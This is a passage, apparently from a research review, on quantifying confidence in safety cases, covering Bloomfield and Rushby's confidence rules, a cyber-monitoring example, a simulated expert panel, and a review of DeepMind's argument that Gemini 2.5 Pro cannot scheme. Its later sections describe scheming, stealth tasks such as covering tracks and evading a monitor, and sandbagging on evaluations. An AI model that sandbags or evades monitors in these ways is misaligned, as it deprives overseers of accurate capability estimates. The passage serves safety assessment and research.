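This handles the extreme cases well, but it makes the result depend on the acceptance threshold. Suppose assessors accept claims with a posterior of at least 80%, and a case has 19 claims at 99% and one at 79%. They reject the last claim, so the case is not sound. If that claim were at 81% instead, the case could pass with an average of 98.1%, which again barely reflects the weak claim. The sum of doubts would give 62%, so it is worth calculating too.

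A threshold of 99% would keep a weak claim from going unnoticed among strong ones, but small doubts would still add up. The probability that 20 independent claims at 99% are all true is only 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby set no numerical threshold, so the strength of their reply depends on the threshold each team chooses. They also illustrate their rules by applying them to an AI cyber-misuse argument in which confidence in one subclaim is only 48%.

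Bloomfield and Rushby reply less convincingly to the objection about counting hazards. Two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If a team splits the first into ten subclaims, also at 95%, the average of the 11 rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that confidence in each smaller part would be lower, as it would if a team divided one test campaign into ten. But confidence need not fall when the parts are hazards. A better solution is to weight the subclaims by risk, so that the ten parts share the original half of the weight and the average stays at 72.5%.

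Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of side-claims clearly improves on one of the methods Graydon and Holloway studied. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues had used a belief network to assess a claim that a system was safe because its engineers had eliminated two hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side-claim, here that the list is complete, so their result would fall from 89.9% to 0.09%, and they would reject the argument anyway.

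### Practitioners' doubts about the numbers

Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber reported distrust of numerical confidence among practitioners, based on structured interviews with 19 of them. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, only one of the 19 spoke positively about quantitative methods. This person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities the networks needed.

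A sample of 19 can reveal the reasons for distrust but not how common it is in the profession. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, have since proposed a specialised language for assessing confidence. They consider numerical methods attractive in principle but find problems with the existing ones.

The interviews also can't show whether the numbers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway propose three ways to test this. Researchers could give several analysts the same argument and see whether they reach similar figures. They could compare the figures for different but equally acceptable arguments about one system. With enough historical records, they could check whether systems given higher confidence figures had fewer accidents. The last test is the hardest, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. But the first is not enough without it, since a method that always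 reported medium confidence would give every analyst the same answer.

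## Weighing evidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to write safety cases. They have no equivalent of the standards for aircraft and cars, so they must decide for themselves when their evidence is strong enough.

Stephen Barrett, of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, has led two attempts to apply Assurance 2.0 to this problem. Both examined inability arguments, or arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular kind of harm. The first used a partly invented safety case about cyberattacks, and the second used a real one published by Google DeepMind.

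### Monitoring for novel cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., February 2025) starts from an existing template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring for novel attacks after release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

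Barrett's team had already tried to supply an argument. In their invented example, the developer can detect a novel attack and take its AI system offline within seven days, before the damage passes $1 billion. The seven-day limit rests on three claims:

- Incident monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates its safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
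- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The example supports the $1 billion limit with a record in which no past attack caused that much damage in the seven days after its detection. This is weak evidence about AI because people carried out those attacks. The record would look much the same whether or not an AI system could do worse, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

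Barrett's team looked most closely at the evidence for the first claim. They imagined two sources of reports: automated analysis of dark-web chat groups, and threat reports that companies' security centres share with each other. Following Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to look for diverse evidence, they suggested that the sources are diverse to the extent that each reveals attacks the other misses.

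Such diversity improves the monitoring, but it counts against the claim that the monitoring detects every attack. Suppose two sources work independently and each reports 20 attacks. If 16 attacks appear in both reports, each source caught 80% of what the other found, so there were probably about 25 attacks in total and the two sources together missed about one. If only 4 appear in both, each source caught 20% of what the other found, which suggests about 100 attacks in total, of which about 64 went unnoticed.

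The team also considered the defeater that attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes succeed for a long time. They thought investigation probably wouldn't resolve this doubt, and the case would then fail. To continue the exercise, they assumed that monitoring would eventually find every attack but might find some late. They treated late detection as a residual doubt and weighed the rest of the evidence without it. Somebody still has to assess that risk, which depends on how much harm an unknown kind of attack could do before it is found, and the developer is monitoring for these attacks because it can't predict them.

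The team did not calculate a confirmation measure for any of this evidence. They noted that experts would have to supply the probabilities, and that Assurance 2.0 included no guidance on how to do so and no threshold for sufficient weight.

### A panel of simulated experts

Barrett's team tried using a language model in place of human experts to obtain probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, a form of structured elicitation that runs in rounds, with a summary of the group's answers after each. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, played 50 experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. The process ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final answer was an average that gave more weight to experts whose estimates changed little between rounds.

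The team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which appeared after 1 December 2023. The model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, although some of the human forecasts came more than six months after the model's data ended and could draw on later news.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful for weighing evidence. If 40% of the events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the human ones, but a safety case needs a forecaster who can reliably distinguish 95% from 99%. As with human experts, 100 questions are too few to demonstrate that ability.

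The team then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber case were to hold. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. When the team repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

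The panel is therefore fairly consistent, which makes its answers easier for outsiders to reproduce. But GPT-4o-mini plays all 50 experts, so they may share its mistakes, much as two tests with the same broken oracle do. Weighting the experts by consistency doesn't correct shared mistakes. Much stronger models are now available and would probably forecast better, but using one of them for the whole panel would still leave the experts with the same mistakes.

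The panel also estimated the probability of defeaters rather than the two likelihoods that Good's measure needs. A team could instead ask the panel how probable the monitoring reports would be if the monitoring caught every attack, and how probable they would be if it missed one in ten. The panel would need to know how the monitoring works to answer well, and the team could explain this in the prompt.

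### Confidence in the seven-day limit

Barrett's team illustrated the calculation with assumed probabilities. They set the posterior at 60% for detection, 90% for the update and 80% for taking the system offline. Multiplying these by confidence in the side-claims gave 48%, 81% and 56%, whose product is about 22%. Summing the doubts instead gives zero confidence, because they add up to 115%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the example in December 2025. Its three steps happen in sequence, and each depends on the success of the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby read the figure for taking the system offline, for instance, as the probability of doing so on time if the earlier steps have succeeded. Under that reading, multiplying the probabilities is correct even though the claims are not independent, and they call the result, 21.772%, exact.

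The result is exact only for the probability that the developer meets all three deadlines, and its five digits come from inputs that Barrett's team made up. The seven-day claim can still be true if the developer misses a deadline. For example, if detection takes two days, the update three and the shutdown one, the system is offline after six days. Barrett's team noted that a faster update would leave more time for the shutdown, but neither calculation accounts for this.

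Barrett's team also asked how confident a developer would need to be in each part to have 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. The calculation has seven parts: three inferences from evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that there are no delays between the steps. If all seven have the same confidence, each needs about 99.3%, whether one multiplies the confidences or adds up the doubts. Reaching that level takes about 12 decibans of evidence for a claim with a prior of 90%, and about 21 for one with a prior of 50%.

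The seven components are only a small part of the full cyber case, so the requirements for the whole case would be higher still. Barrett's team expected such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about what people will do in the future. They suggested that diverse lines of argument, or a claim that includes a probability, might help. For example, a developer could probably find much better evidence that monitoring detects at least 90% of novel attacks within a day than that it detects all of them. The rest of the case would then have to show that the remaining 10% pose an acceptable risk.

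### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In July 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. Based on tests, they claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

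Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, including Bloomfield, used Assurance 2.0 to examine DeepMind's argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work and had little contact with DeepMind.

Two of the reviewers weighed the test results. For each claim, they made the comparison behind Good's measure but did not report likelihood ratios, because they considered the likelihoods too subjective and the tests too closely related. They used five categories, which were strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral evidence, and disconfirmation. They set no threshold for accepting a claim.

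| Claim | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini fails the awareness tasks | Moderate confirmation |
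| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

The second and fifth claims look like measured claims, which should follow almost directly from the test record. But the reviewers were asking whether the results robustly show poor performance, so they gave these claims only moderate confirmation. DeepMind had warned that its human comparison data were sparse and noisy, and that better ways of prompting or equipping the model might change the results.

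Most of the weight for the stealth claim came from two of the five stealth tests. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and cover its tracks. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring program would not detect it. A model with top human-level stealth should have done better than Gemini on both. A third test also required long-term planning, so a stealthy model could fail it by planning badly.

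The reviewers were less consistent about the other two tests. In one of these tests, models influenced people's decisions without being noticed 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers treat both tests as nearly uninformative about stealth in one appendix, but count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. If they had estimated likelihood ratios, they would have had to decide whether each one was above or below 1.

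Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as only about three distinct tests. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 2, eleven independent tests would provide 33 decibans of evidence, while three would provide 9.

The reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the process made them look at it from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". This is understandable, since a verdict of "weak confirmation" can't settle a decision when nobody has said how much confirmation is enough. Even a rough range for "weak" would have been more useful. If it meant a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3, a reader who was 80% confident that Gemini lacked the necessary stealth would know that the tests should raise that confidence to 92% at most.

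Stronger test results would not have been enough to support the whole argument, because the reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. Nobody had to hide the update, because the company's ordinary controls let it through. Their second example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is below the $1 billion in losses they used to define severe harm. Both events were accidents rather than sabotage, but they show that a single change can do great damage if it passes review.

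### Why a model may fail a test of an ability it has

In an inability argument, the claim C is that the model lacks an ability, and the reassuring evidence E is that it fails a test for that ability. P(E|¬C) is therefore the probability that a model with the ability would fail the test anyway.

An invented example shows how quickly the weight falls as this probability rises. Suppose a model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails 5% of the time if the test works as intended. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the tasks miss the kind of ability that matters, a 10% chance that the evaluators don't bring out the model's full ability, and a 10% chance that a capable model fails on purpose. For simplicity, assume that these problems are independent and that any one of them makes a capable model certain to fail.

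| Problems included | Probability that a capable model fails | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 | 13.0 |
| Wrong tasks | 24% | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Wrong tasks and poor elicitation | 32% | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| All three | 38% | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Running the same test many more times would raise the final figure only to 4.5 decibans, because the three problems would affect every run.

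The first problem is that evaluators can't safely let a model try to cause severe harm, so they use proxy tasks that are supposed to require the same ability. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on such proxies weakens the deductive basis of safety arguments for AI. For example, DeepMind's awareness tasks mostly took place in a single session on a Linux computer. A model that did badly on them might still learn about its surroundings over many sessions if it had a memory, or from documents that employees gave it.

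A proxy task can also require skills unrelated to the ability in question. A model that understands its situation may still fail to edit a configuration file because it uses tools poorly or gives up too soon. Such a model may be unlikely to cause much harm for now, but its failure supports a claim about tool use or persistence, and developers are working to improve both.

The second problem is poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example with better prompts, extra tools or further training. A failed attempt sets only a lower limit on what the model can do. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, although in use it might be combined with tools, memory and other software. Testing the full system would reduce P(E|¬C), but the result would apply only until somebody found a better way to use the model.

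The third problem is that a model may recognise it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind listed both evaluation awareness and sandbagging as possible defeaters. The reviewers complained that DeepMind had neither ruled out sandbagging nor calculated how much it would matter. They did not estimate the probability of sandbagging themselves, so their review shows that the doubt is relevant but not how large it is.

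Sandbagging limits the weight of any behavioural test, as a broken oracle does. The limit is 20 decibans if a capable model would sandbag 1% of the time, 10 decibans at 10%, and 3 at 50%. These probabilities are for models that have the dangerous ability, because sandbagging means concealing an ability the model has. An estimate for models in general, such as the simulated panel's 19% for scheming, could therefore be far too low.

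Sandbagging also weakens DeepMind's two-part argument, which needed to show only that the model lacked stealth or lacked situational awareness. Each set of tests is a less reliable backup for the other if a model can deliberately fail both. A model with good situational awareness would be better at recognising both sets of tests, and a stealthy one would be better at hiding that it had failed them on purpose. The most dangerous models may therefore be the most likely to fail both.

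The reviewers listed the lack of a proof against sandbagging as one of the gaps in DeepMind's case. Developers probably can't be expected to provide a proof, but they could try to estimate how often sandbagging would go undetected. For example, they could train copies of a model to have an ability and conceal it, then count how often evaluators find the ability without knowing which copies were trained this way. As with planted faults in software, the concealed ability would have to be as hard to find as one hidden by real sandbagging.

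The results also go out of date. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to increase situational awareness because it makes models more useful. The prior probability that a model lacks the ability therefore falls with each generation, and developers need stronger evidence to be equally confident that it is absent. The old tests may also become easier for the model to recognise.

A company that buys access to a model faces similar difficulties. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They used DeepMind's case as one component of the company's safety case. They concluded that customers would benefit from such component cases, but that frontier developers do not currently make them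 available. To use one properly, the robotics company would need to know the likelihoods behind it and whether they still hold with its own tools and oversight.

### Whether anyone sets a numerical threshold for evidence

AI companies already publish thresholds in their safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks. But the most common kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is the capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks and found that most capability thresholds use vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic are unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

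Numbers for capability or harm are easy to mistake for a threshold on evidence:

| What the threshold limits | Example | In the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Making AI progress five times as fast as in 2024, for several months (OpenAI) | Common, but seldom numerical |
| How much harm counts as severe | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks (xAI) | A few give numbers |
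| How probable severe harm may be | Less than a 1% chance per year | None combines probability and severity |
| How strong the evidence must be | A posterior of at least 99% | Stelling and colleagues report none |

Regulators have not set a threshold for evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk but leaves the figures to them. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. A company whose framework states no threshold for evidence therefore cannot be fined for violating one.

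A developer that set a limit on risk could use it to calculate how confident its evidence must make it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers express the risk they will tolerate as probability times severity over a period, such as less than a given chance of a given amount of damage per year. Suppose a company will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe harm from scheming. It thinks a model with the necessary abilities would have a 1% chance per year of causing such harm, and a model without them would have almost none. The company then has to be at least 99% confident that its model lacks those abilities.

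If the company starts out 90% confident, it needs 10.4 decibans of evidence. The test with all three problems provides 4.2 decibans, which raises its confidence to only about 96%. The company could look for a different kind of evidence or improve its oversight of the model. If better oversight cut the yearly chance of harm from a capable model to 0.2%, the required confidence would fall to 95%, and the same test result would be enough. The company would also need evidence that the oversight works.
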